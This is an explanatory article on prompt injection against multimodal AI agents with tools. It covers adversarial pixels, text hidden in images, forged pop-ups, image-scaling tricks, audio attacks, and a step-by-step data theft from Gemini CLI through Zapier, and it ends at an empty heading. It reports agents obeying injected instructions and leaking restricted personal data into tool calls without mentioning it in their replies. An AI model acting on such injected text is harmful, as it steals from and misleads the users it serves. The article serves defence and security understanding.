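# Prompt injection in multimodal AI systems with tools: from altered responses to external actions

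## What is prompt injection, and what do images and tools add?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker puts an instruction in the model's input, and the model follows it even though neither the user nor the operator (the company or person running the software) gave it. In the mildest cases, the user gets a silly or slanted answer. But many of these systems are now multimodal, meaning they accept images, audio or video as well as text, and many can also use tools to send messages, change records or run commands. An instruction printed in a stranger's photograph can therefore lead the system to add an entry to a company's accounts.

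### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software combines the instructions and the conversation so far into one prompt and translates it into a sequence of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from that sequence, and the software turns them back into text. If the user has asked about a web page, the page goes into the same sequence as the request. An image is converted differently, but its content goes into the same input.

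In OpenAI's interface, each item in the initial prompt is labeled with a role. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results are also labeled, and the model is meant to use them as information, not follow them as instructions. Models learn to follow these labels in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent who is speaking and found that a passage's style affects this representation more than its label does. Models therefore have a tendency, often a strong one, to follow the ranking of roles, and an attacker needs only one input on which that tendency fails.

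### The name, and the trouble with the analogy

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The prompt asked for a translation from English to French, and the text for translation contained a sentence telling the model to drop the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed a name for this; Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took it from SQL injection. (The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but Willison's post made it common.)

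Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types more SQL can get the database to run it, for example to delete a table. Developers were building on GPT-3 in the same way, by joining a stranger's text to their own instructions. The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command.

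Willison hoped for something similar, an interface that would take instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had this, but injection through the data input still worked because separating the inputs in the interface does not keep them separate inside the model. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that separate inputs were extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

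The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in December 2025 and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, worried that experienced web engineers would hear "injection" and assume a known fix exists. A database engine carries out instructions, but it stores data or uses it in a query, so a fix can keep the two separate. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers can train a model to prefer its instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

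He therefore prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with low privileges induces to use its high privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging. Language models may be unsuitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

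David C forecasts that prompt injection may *never* have a full fix. The technology is changing quickly, but nothing since has overturned that forecast. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), still described the problem as unsolved. Fogel gave the same reason as David C, telling a London trade conference that models process their input as a single token sequence with no reliable way to enforce privileges inside it.

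The analogy with SQL injection fails in other ways too. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), SQL injection arrives as text and behaves the same way every time, whereas prompt injection can arrive as text, image or audio, and may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The paper also classes the damage from SQL injection as limited to the database, while prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to access. That last contrast is slightly overstated, since David C notes that SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run code on the database server. But how far a prompt injection reaches does depend on what the operator has connected to the model.

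### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker wants

In Goodside's experiments, the user was also the attacker. This is called direct prompt injection, and it usually harms the operator. Within days of Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and Twitter users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and talk about overthrowing the president.

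In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, introduced the idea in February 2023, when chatbots had just begun to fetch web pages. The attacker has no access to the conversation, but writes an instruction into material that the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. One of the paper's targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the page open in the Edge browser from a sidebar. Text on that page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a pile of CVs, in which one candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve him. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect attacks also scale well, because a single poisoned page can affect every user whose software retrieves it.

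People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a drug. Willison (2024) objects to this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker is trying to subvert. A jailbreak attacks the safety filters in the model, while a prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Willison says there is no prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

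The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters because an injected instruction can call for an ordinary action. Assistants routinely forward emails, and safety training doesn't teach them to refuse, but forwarding an email becomes harmful when the wrong person requests it. Brodt and colleagues therefore treat injection and jailbreaking as separate steps that often occur together: injection gets the instruction into the model's input, and jailbreaking is necessary only if the model would otherwise refuse. This means a model could refuse every dangerous request and still be easy to attack through prompt injection.

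### One turn of an agent

A chatbot answers, whereas an agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model emits a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function.

That software is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. Some writers call the same thing a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from, and "harness" for the layer that calls the model,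 handles its tool calls and decides when to stop.

Take an expense assistant. An employee photographs the receipt from a business lunch, uploads the picture and asks the assistant to file it. The assistant has one tool, which creates a record in the company's expense system. A single turn goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the input: the operator's instructions, a description of the tool, the conversation so far, the employee's request and the photograph. The photograph is where untrusted content enters. The restaurant's till printed the words on that receipt, and neither the employee nor the company had any say in them.
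2. The model produces its output. This could be a reply in plain text, but here it is a tool call that names the filing function and gives an amount, a date, a merchant and a cost category.
3. The harness parses the call, separating the function's name from its arguments. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.
4. The harness checks permissions. In the software that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes, developers can approve some tools in advance, block others outright, or require approval for every call. If the harness denies a call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
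5. The harness executes the call, and the expense system stores a new record. This is where effects leave.
6. The harness adds the result, perhaps a confirmation number, to the input and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

(Anthropic calls each such round trip a turn. Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the agent's final reply, which may take hundreds of tool calls.)

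Receipts often include instructions to the customer, such as to keep this copy or rate the service online, and a working assistant treats these as printed text. Suppose the footer also has a line addressed to expense software, naming a cost category. If the model handles that line as though the employee had typed it, the tool call in step 2 carries the wrong category. The rest of the system then works as designed. The parser accepts the call because it is well formed, the permission check passes because the company allows the tool, and the database stores what it receives. The mistake happened inside the model, and the call has no field recording where the category came from.

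The employee may not notice either. The assistant's closing message, that it has filed the lunch, is true but incomplete. Anthropic's guide to evaluations distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has brought about. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking at the end of the conversation, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An injected agent can do the reverse and change the database without reporting it.

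At every step of the loop, the harness normally sends the whole conversation back to the model, so a line on a receipt from ten minutes ago is still in the input when the employee asks for something else. (When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.) Step 6 also gives an attacker a way in. A confirmation number is harmless, but a tool that fetches a colleague's comments or a supplier's web page returns text that an outsider may have written, and the harness feeds it to the model in the same way.

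### Wider ways in, wider consequences

Images and tools change different ends of this loop. Images add ways for injected instructions to enter. Greshake and colleagues built an example of a prompt hidden in an image in 2023, and in 2026 Brodt and colleagues counted every kind of content that a multimodal system takes in as a possible route for injection. The instruction may be legible print, as on the receipt, or an alteration to the picture that a person would not notice. People also share pictures without inspecting them closely. The employee checked that the photograph showed the right lunch and had no reason to read the footer.

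Tools increase the harm that a prompt injection can do. Anthropic's documentation notes that without tools, its model can only respond with text. A misled model can then do harm only if a person or another system acts on what it writes. When a system uses tools to act on the model's output, David C equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Permission checks can keep the actual damage well below that maximum, but it is useful for comparing systems because it depends on which tools are connected and hardly at all on the model. Poireault reports Fogel as saying that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real-world actions.

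Either change can occur without the other. An app that describes photographs to its user gives attackers many opportunities to insert instructions, but it can only produce text. A coding agent that works only from its owner's typed requests and files can do a great deal, but strangers have little opportunity to give it instructions. The expense assistant has some of both, but its only tool creates expense records, so the worst a receipt can cause is bad expense records. If the same assistant is connected to the employee's mailbox and the company's payment system, the same receipt can lead to fraudulent payments and emails in the employee's name, with no change to the model. If the assistant can also edit its own saved instructions or permission settings, an injection can start by loosening those.

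## How can an image, a screen or a recording carry an instruction?

An injected instruction can affect a model only if it is in the sequence the model processes. Typed text enters that sequence through a lookup in the model's vocabulary. Images and sounds have no entries in an ordinary vocabulary, so a multimodal model needs extra components to add them to the sequence, and attackers have found ways to exploit most of these components.

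### From pixels to a place in the sequence

Inside a model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* explains how images join text in Llama 4, a family of models from Meta:

1. Software resizes the image, cuts it into tiles and puts its colour values on a standard scale.
2. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each.
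3. A further step, called projection, converts the patch vectors into the format of the language model's own text vectors.
4. The software turns the user's typed request into tokens and builds one sequence, with placeholders where the image belongs.
5. The patch vectors replace the placeholders, and the model processes the whole sequence together.

Older models work in much the same way. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, give a formula for two of them, which in simplified form is:

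output = D( E(text) ‖ V(image) )

E looks up the vectors for the words, V turns the image into vectors, ‖ joins the two lists end to end, and D generates the reply from the combined list. Special tokens can mark where an image starts and stops, but they don't identify who made it. An uploaded photograph is also part of the user's message, so it has the user's role label.

Training lets a printed word act like a typed one. In NVIDIA's example, the vector for a patch showing a "STOP" sign lies close to the vector for the typed word "STOP". How close the two kinds of vector come depends on the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not make a picture whose vectors matched those of a typed prompt, because the image encoder and the text vectors came from separately trained networks. Researchers call this mismatch the modality gap. An attack can still work without matching vectors if the picture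 has the same effect on the output as the typed prompt would.

### Pixel changes computed against a known model

In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried adding a written prompt to an image or a spoken one to a recording. Neither method worked on LLaVA or PandaGPT, two open models. They then used adversarial examples, an older technique in which a computed change to an input alters a neural network's output. The attacker picks a target reply, measures how far the model's reply is from it, and adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference. This calculation requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

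Some of the images made the chatbot output a fixed text, such as a phishing message. Others made the model begin its reply by stating an instruction and promising to follow it. That reply stayed in the conversation history, so the model now had the instruction as ordinary text and followed it in later replies. In one demonstration, LLaVA talked like a pirate about the picture for the rest of the conversation. The attack was not very stealthy, since the user could read the instruction in the first reply. The paper gives examples but no success rates.

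Two months later, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) systematically measured success rates against a version of LLaVA in *Image Hijacks*. Barely noticeable changes to an image made the model repeat a chosen sentence in response to nearly all of 1,000 requests not used to compute the image. In up to 96% of tests, other images made the model write a correctly formatted command to email the user's text to the attacker. The email assistant was hypothetical, so nothing was sent. The attacks failed when the researchers allowed only the smallest pixel changes.

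The attacks also failed on models they weren't computed against. An image computed against LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, or vice versa. An image computed against two models at once succeeded in 99.8% of tests on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third model. This was a serious limit, because attackers don't have the weights of most commercial models. When an attack does work, the user sees at most a slightly grainy picture. A filter that looks for text usually finds nothing, because the picture doesn't need to contain any letters.

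In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) present CrossInject, an attack designed to work without the target model's weights. It uses openly available vision encoders to compute a change to an image, and combines this with two pieces of malicious text, one in the user's command and one in a document or web page that the agent consults. They tested it on agents built on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. An earlier method that altered only the image had a 0% success rate in every test. In one set of tests, CrossInject succeeded in 84% to 97% of cases, depending on the agent, and in 67% to 78% when the image change was left out.

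So the picture helped, but the text accounted for most of the effect, and an attacker who can already rewrite the user's command has little need of a picture. The same caveat applies to the paper's test with a small self-driving vehicle. The experimenters gave the vehicle a malicious order as though they were its user, and with that order alone it ignored a stop sign in 4 of 10 runs. With the full method, which included an altered stop sign, it did so in 9.

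### Words and puzzles in a picture

Models have since become much better at reading text in images, so the crude approach of writing an instruction in the picture can work. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, only control over what the picture shows or over an object that somebody will photograph.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) added sentences to photographs of everyday scenes, telling GPT-4-turbo to ignore the scene and output a fixed string. GPT-4-turbo was already an old model when the paper appeared in March 2026. In bright lettering, their twelve wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of tests. Blending the letters into the background to hide them from people made the attack weaker. The best compromise between hiding the text and keeping the attack effective succeeded in 64% of tests. The most thorough blending never got above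 10%, because the model often failed to detect the text too.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Each test used an image with no user request, so the sentence in the picture didn't have to compete with a user's instruction. The researchers also used pixel differences to estimate how well they had hidden the text, which is a poor substitute for asking people whether they could see it.

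A filter that checks only typed text misses all of these sentences. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into typed text, should catch the bright ones and may miss the faint ones. But OCR can't detect an instruction in a picture without writing. NVIDIA's researchers showed models a printer, a person waving and a globe, and the models solved the puzzle and wrote a program to print "hello world". Other rows of icons stood for commands to read or delete a file. A person would notice the icons but might not see an instruction in them. NVIDIA presents these as demonstrations and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often a model would follow such a puzzle when its user had asked for something else.

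### Reading is different from obeying

Models normally treat words in a picture, such as the notes to the customer on the lunch receipt, as content rather than instructions. An injection through a picture therefore works only if the model can read the words and then acts on them, even though its training favours the user's request.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how often web agents reported text hidden in images and how often they took actions that served the attacker. They put the images on web pages and had agents navigate the pages. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 68% of cases but took such an action in only 4%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 4%. The 4% may overstate the effect, since both agents also took such actions about 2% of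 the time with the comparison images.

This gap makes it important to check what a study counts as success. The main results in the same paper measure only whether a model recovers the hidden words when asked what text it can see. Although this is a fair test of how well the words are hidden, it doesn't reliably show how often an agent would be hijacked.

A model may treat words in an image as data because it was trained to, because the user's request is clear, or because the words are unrelated to the task, but none of these guarantees that it will. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label in the model's internal representation of who is speaking. Some text in images is also meant to be followed.

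### Forged interface elements

An agent that operates a phone or a computer has to act on some of what appears on the screen. If a dialog box shows that the session has expired and includes a prompt to sign in again, the agent should usually do so. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of using what is on the screen to decide what to do without letting it redirect the task. An attacker can exploit this with a forged screen element that misstates the situation, even if none of its wording is aimed at an AI.

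Li and colleagues built false messages into 13 Android apps, each with a harmless decoy button. A message might state, for example, that a feature was locked until the user verified an account. When they compared simple versions of nine strategies, agents pressed the decoy in 42% of tests on average if the message made a false statement about the state of the app, and in 12% if it only promoted the decoy over the real buttons. The result makes sense, because if a feature really were locked, pressing the button that unlocks it would be a reasonable step.

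In tests with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, longer reasoning made the agent more likely to press the decoy. It did so on 43% of ordinary tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 79% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning for longer returns to the false message repeatedly and treats it as evidence each time.

To forge an element, the attacker must control something that draws on the screen, such as a web page, an advertisement or an app. In this study the attacker alters the app before release, without knowing what users will ask their agents to do. A text filter can read the forged message but can't detect from the wording that it is false, because an ordinary dialog box would use the same words.

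A person might recognise a fake pop-up, but people use agents so that they don't have to watch the screen. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) included forged pop-ups in 50 of their 300 desktop tasks and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the option that trusted the pop-up. Given three attempts at each task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked that option at least once in 94% of these tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. Agents generally did worse on dangers in their surroundings, such as pop-ups and phishing pages, than on tasks where the harm came from their own actions. Ding and colleagues found this surprising because dangers in the surroundings are often obvious to a human.

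Another attack uses a fake alert without putting an instruction into the model's input. An agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do and then clicks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), the delay between screenshot and click averaged 6.5 seconds. An attacker who can open windows on the user's desktop can cover the screen with a fake warning during that delay, so the click lands on the warning. The agent never remarked on the new window in these tests. The attack looks like prompt injection to an observer, but training the model to ignore injected text would not help, because the model chose its click from an accurate screenshot taken before the warning appeared.

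### When the user and the model see different pictures

Even a user who watches the screen may not see what the agent sees. A phone's screenshot includes the area behind the front camera, where the display cannot show anything. It also captures text whose colour almost matches the background. Some agents also read the accessibility descriptions that apps provide for screen-reading software, which most users never see. Li and colleagues hid instructions in all three ways.

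The researchers also checked whether people would notice the faint text. None of the 186 participants who looked at a screenshot mentioned it, and 89% reported nothing unusual. After being told where to look, 37% still couldn't see it. Another nine people used the app on their own phones, and none noticed the text.

Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them, while the user still sees the original. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that shrinking combines several pixels into one and gives some of the original pixels more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can prepare an image with text that appears only in the smaller version. Trail of Bits compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by sampling it at intervals. If the samples are too far apart, the copy shows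 a pattern that was never on the ribbon.

The company got this to work on several live products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Google's Gemini CLI, where the hidden text then triggered tools. The attacker needs to control the picture and work out how the target system shrinks it, since software libraries do this differently. A filter that runs OCR on the original upload will miss the text, so it would have to check the version the model receives.

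Some techniques need more shrinking than others. Zhao and colleagues made their pictures with an image generator, and the text in them emerged only under severe shrinking. When they reduced the pictures from 512 pixels on each side to 64, in 59% of cases models recovered text they had missed at full size. At 336 pixels, this fell to 6%. The researchers call the smallest size a stress test and do not claim that the full-size text is invisible to people.

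### Speech and sound

Early voice assistants turned speech into text and passed the text on. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer models take in sound directly. Some have extra vocabulary entries for short pieces of audio, some project acoustic features into the same space as text vectors, much as with image patches, and some do both. Models are especially likely to confuse data with instructions when the input is speech, because the same model has to follow a user's spoken instructions in a voice chat and transcribe what people say in a recorded meeting.

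Chen and colleagues studied attacks through recordings that a user obtains from someone else, such as a video or a meeting. The attacker can alter the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. As in the 2023 work on images, the altered sound makes the model write an instruction into its own reply and then follow that instruction. The researchers disguised the changes as reverberation, so to a listener the recording would seem to come from a slightly echoing room. A filter that works from a separate transcript would probably find only the original words.

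This attack also requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. That is less of an obstacle than it was for Bailey and colleagues, because many companies now publish models closely related to their commercial ones. The method worked on all 13 open models that Chen and colleagues tried, and it got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions.

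Other attacks need only a loudspeaker near the user. There was a harmless precedent in January 2017, when a television presenter quoted a child's order for a dollhouse and set off viewers' Alexa devices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested a deliberate version in which the malicious speech plays while the user is talking. What the user notices depends on the kind of sound:

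- Ultrasound is inaudible to people, but some microphones convert it into a signal that the model can interpret.
- Distorted speech sounds like background noise.
- Very fast speech, or speech in a dialect or foreign language, is audible, but the user may not understand it or pay attention.

A filter could transcribe the foreign sentence correctly and still miss the problem, because a transcript doesn't show that a stranger was speaking.

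The attacks succeeded in an average of 49% of tests across 11 models in a simulated environment with digitally mixed audio. Success rates ranged from 6% for whispered commands to 82% for one ultrasonic method. In physical tests, the inaudible attacks weakened noticeably with distance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the smallest share of injected commands, 27%. But it carried out only 42% of its users' commands when there was no attack, so poor comprehension may explain much of its apparent resistance. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of its users' commands and followed 69% of the attackers'.

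## How does a changed answer become an action?

A stranger's spoken command to a voice agent has an outside effect only if the model emits a tool call and the harness executes it. The agent instructions in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, state that describing a result in plain text does not execute the tool. So if an injection only makes a model write that it has emailed a file, the claim is false and no email is sent.

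### The user's own credentials

A stranger would need a password to open an employee's calendar, but an injected agent doesn't, because the employee has already signed in. The documentation for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, describes the usual arrangement. When a tool needs a login, a browser window opens and the user signs in. Gemini CLI then stores an access token, checks it before each connection and renews it when it expires. The calendar service receives a request with a valid token, but the token doesn't show whether the request began with the employee or with an instruction in an image.

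OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies not to confuse a valid credential with permission for everything the credential makes possible. In its example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, so the payment system accepts the payment. But a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. An attacker can deliberately exploit the same gap through prompt injection.

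### Tool, arguments and results

Dong, Lu and colleagues explain in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) that an injected instruction can influence an agent's actions by affecting which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

A change of tool is the easiest change to notice. Suppose the expense assistant can also use the employee's mailbox. The employee only asks it to file a lunch receipt, but a line on the receipt gets it to send an email. The log will then contain a call unrelated to the request. An operator can prevent this call by not connecting the mailbox.

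Changed arguments are harder to spot, because the agent uses the right tool for the right task. Dong and colleagues tested this with text rather than images. They asked agents to draft material for a product offer and gave them an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The tool had fields for these details, and most versions of the prompt included an untrusted memo claiming that a review required them. They ran 120 sessions with five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. In 90 of these, the prompt restricted the use of personal details, but in 40 of those 90 the model still copied at least one detail into the tool call.

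The strictest policy banned all four details for this purpose and explicitly took precedence over any memo. Models still leaked in 8 of 30 sessions under that policy. All eight involved Claude models, while the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing. The samples are small, with six sessions per model at each level of strictness. Some sessions had no memo, only empty fields for the data, and the results don't isolate the memo's effect, so the models may have overshared in some cases without any attack.

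The replies did not reliably show what had happened. Across all the sessions, the DeepSeek models leaked 26 times, and a keyword search of their responses found no discussion of an exception to the policy. If an application shows the user only the reply or the name of the tool, the user cannot notice the leak.

Permission to use a tool doesn't settle which data may go into it, so Dong and colleagues define a violation in terms of the data. Let d be a piece of data from source s, which the model puts in field f of a call with purpose p and destination r. In simplified form:

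violation = (d is in the model's input) AND (the model puts d in f) AND NOT allow(s, d, p, r, f)

executed disclosure = violation AND (the harness executes the call)

The operator's policy determines what is allowed. For example, it may allow an employee's home address in a delivery request but not in a support ticket. The two definitions are separate because the harness can still block a bad call after the model produces it. In this study, the researchers captured every call locally and sent nothing to an outside recipient.

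An injection can also change how the model interprets a correct tool result. Suppose a line on an invoice leads the assistant to treat the supplier's stored bank details as out of date. The assistant looks up those details successfully before paying, but still sends the money to the wrong account. One such misreading can affect many later tool calls. Li and colleagues misled agents in a similar way by putting forged messages into Android apps.

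### A stricter target than a wrong answer

An attacker who only wants to change an answer has some room for error, because a reply can mislead the user even if it contains a spelling mistake. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) counted an attack as successful if the visible reply contained an added marker, followed a different format or was replaced by a set phrase.

A parser must accept a tool call before it can run. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model must use its native format for tool calls, so Python code that would make the same call doesn't count. The function name and arguments must be precise, and a single spelling mistake can make the call fail. Gemini CLI also checks the arguments against the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields the tool accepts.

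The difference in difficulty may be very large. An image classifier with K categories has K possible outputs, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible outputs that are 20 tokens long. Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why pixel changes computed on open models rarely work on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Two methods of that kind never produced the attacker's chosen call on any of six models, and another did so in at most 10% of tests. Their own method worked much better, but it still got Claude Opus 4.7 to make the chosen call less often (47% of tests) than to reveal private data (90%).

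This strictness protects users less than the arithmetic implies. The harness gives the model the name and description of every tool, and developers train models to fill in calls correctly, so an attacker who gets the model to adopt a goal can leave the formatting to the model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues counted only calls that matched the attacker's specification exactly, but any email containing the right data would probably be enough for someone trying to steal it. A malformed call doesn't necessarily end the attack either, since many harnesses return the error to the model, which can try again. A schema check also covers only form, so a payment to a fraudster passes as long as the account number has the right number of digits.

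### From an uploaded image to a stranger's inbox

In image-scaling research published in August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated a complete attack, from uploaded image to stolen data. The researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to models. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but the smaller version that the model received contained an instruction. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user couldn't see that version. The model then used Zapier's tools to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, and the software never asked the user to confirm.

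This theft relied in turn on the image, the model, the tool call, the automatic approval and the connected service. Without any one of them, it would have failed or at least been harder.

If the user had seen the version of the image that the model received, the text would have been visible and the user could have stopped there. This attack could not have begun without the image, but the attacker would still have had other methods available. Researchers had already demonstrated prompt injections against several coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some of those attacks stole data and others ran code.

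If the model had treated the words as part of the picture, the user would have received a description of an image containing strange text. That was by far the more common outcome when Zhao and colleagues tested web agents with hidden text. Trail of Bits gives no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the model can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

If the model had only written that it was sending the calendar, nothing would have left the computer. The theft presumably took at least two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, with the model copying the results of the first into the arguments of the second. Gemini CLI lets users exclude individual tools that a server offers. Without the email tool, the model could still have read the calendar, but it would have needed another way to send the data out.

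Gemini CLI has a setting that marks a server as trusted and skips every confirmation for that server's tools. Google's documentation lists this setting as off by default, but the default configuration for the Zapier server, which Trail of Bits used, turned it on. A user who followed the standard setup could therefore lose the confirmations without choosing to.

With the setting off, Gemini CLI would have asked before running the tool. A request to read the calendar would have looked odd to someone who had just uploaded a picture. But the user can answer such a request by allowing the tool, or everything on the server, from then on, and a user who had done this earlier would have been no safer than the one in the demonstration. (Whether people read approval requests carefully is another matter.)

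Some developers have since required more user approval, and others less. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April on a separate flaw in Gemini CLI that might let an attacker run code on a machine by planting a configuration file in a folder. Google's fix requires someone to mark the folder as trusted before the software uses its configuration files. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic has made "auto mode", which spares users from approving each action, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

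**The connected service.** The injection could reach the appointments by this route only because the user had connected Zapier and Zapier had access to the calendar. Otherwise, it would have been limited to Gemini CLI's built-in features and whatever else the user had connected. Zapier worked normally in the demonstration, carrying out a request that came from the user's own software with the user's authorisation.

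The hidden text also reached the model in Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio (a Google platform for developers), Gemini's programming interface and Genspark, a non-Google AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image while the model worked from the smaller one, so a user who checked the screen would not have seen the hidden text. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports that other products are probably vulnerable too. Trail of Bits describes the data theft step by step only for Gemini CLI, and the same image would do much less in a product with no calendar or email connected.

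Trail of Bits recommends that developers stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If they must transform an image, they should show the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools. The company advises against just looking for the safest shrinking method, because attacks aren't limited to the methods it studied. Its strongest recommendation is that no input, especially text in an image, should be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation would also help against injections in emails or web pages, where image previews don't help.

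### The same injection in different systems

In a system with no tools, an image like the one Trail of Bits used can change the reply. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tests six models in this situation and shows that an injection doesn't always change even the reply. GPT-5-nano added a marker or changed its format in more than 70% of tests when the injection arrived as text, but never when it arrived in an image of the page. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) classes misinformation in a reply as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That ranking is generally fair, but a slanted summary could still lead a recruiter to turn down the best candidate.

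A reply can also leak data if the app displays images or links. When an app loads an image from a web address the model wrote, it sends a request to that address, which can contain private information. The security company Tenable found that Google guards against this in Gemini by redirecting links through one of its own addresses, restricting images and cutting off suspicious output. Tenable's researchers therefore tested whether one of Gemini's tools could send the data out instead.

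Read-only tools give an injection access to more data. If the system can read the calendar but cannot send anything, the model may put the appointments in its reply, which only the user sees. But "read-only" usually means that a tool leaves the user's records unchanged, which is also true of a tool that fetches web pages. Every fetch sends a request to a server, possibly one that the attacker runs. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain the ability to write after an update, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

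Once the system has tools that send or change things, the injection can do what it did in the demonstration. OpenAI proposes assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else must make a separate decision. An agent that drafts a reply to a customer and waits for approval has a much smaller maximum effect than one that sends the reply itself. But approval covers only the sending. By the time a person reviews the draft, the agent has already read the customer's records and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

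### Permissions that are harmless alone

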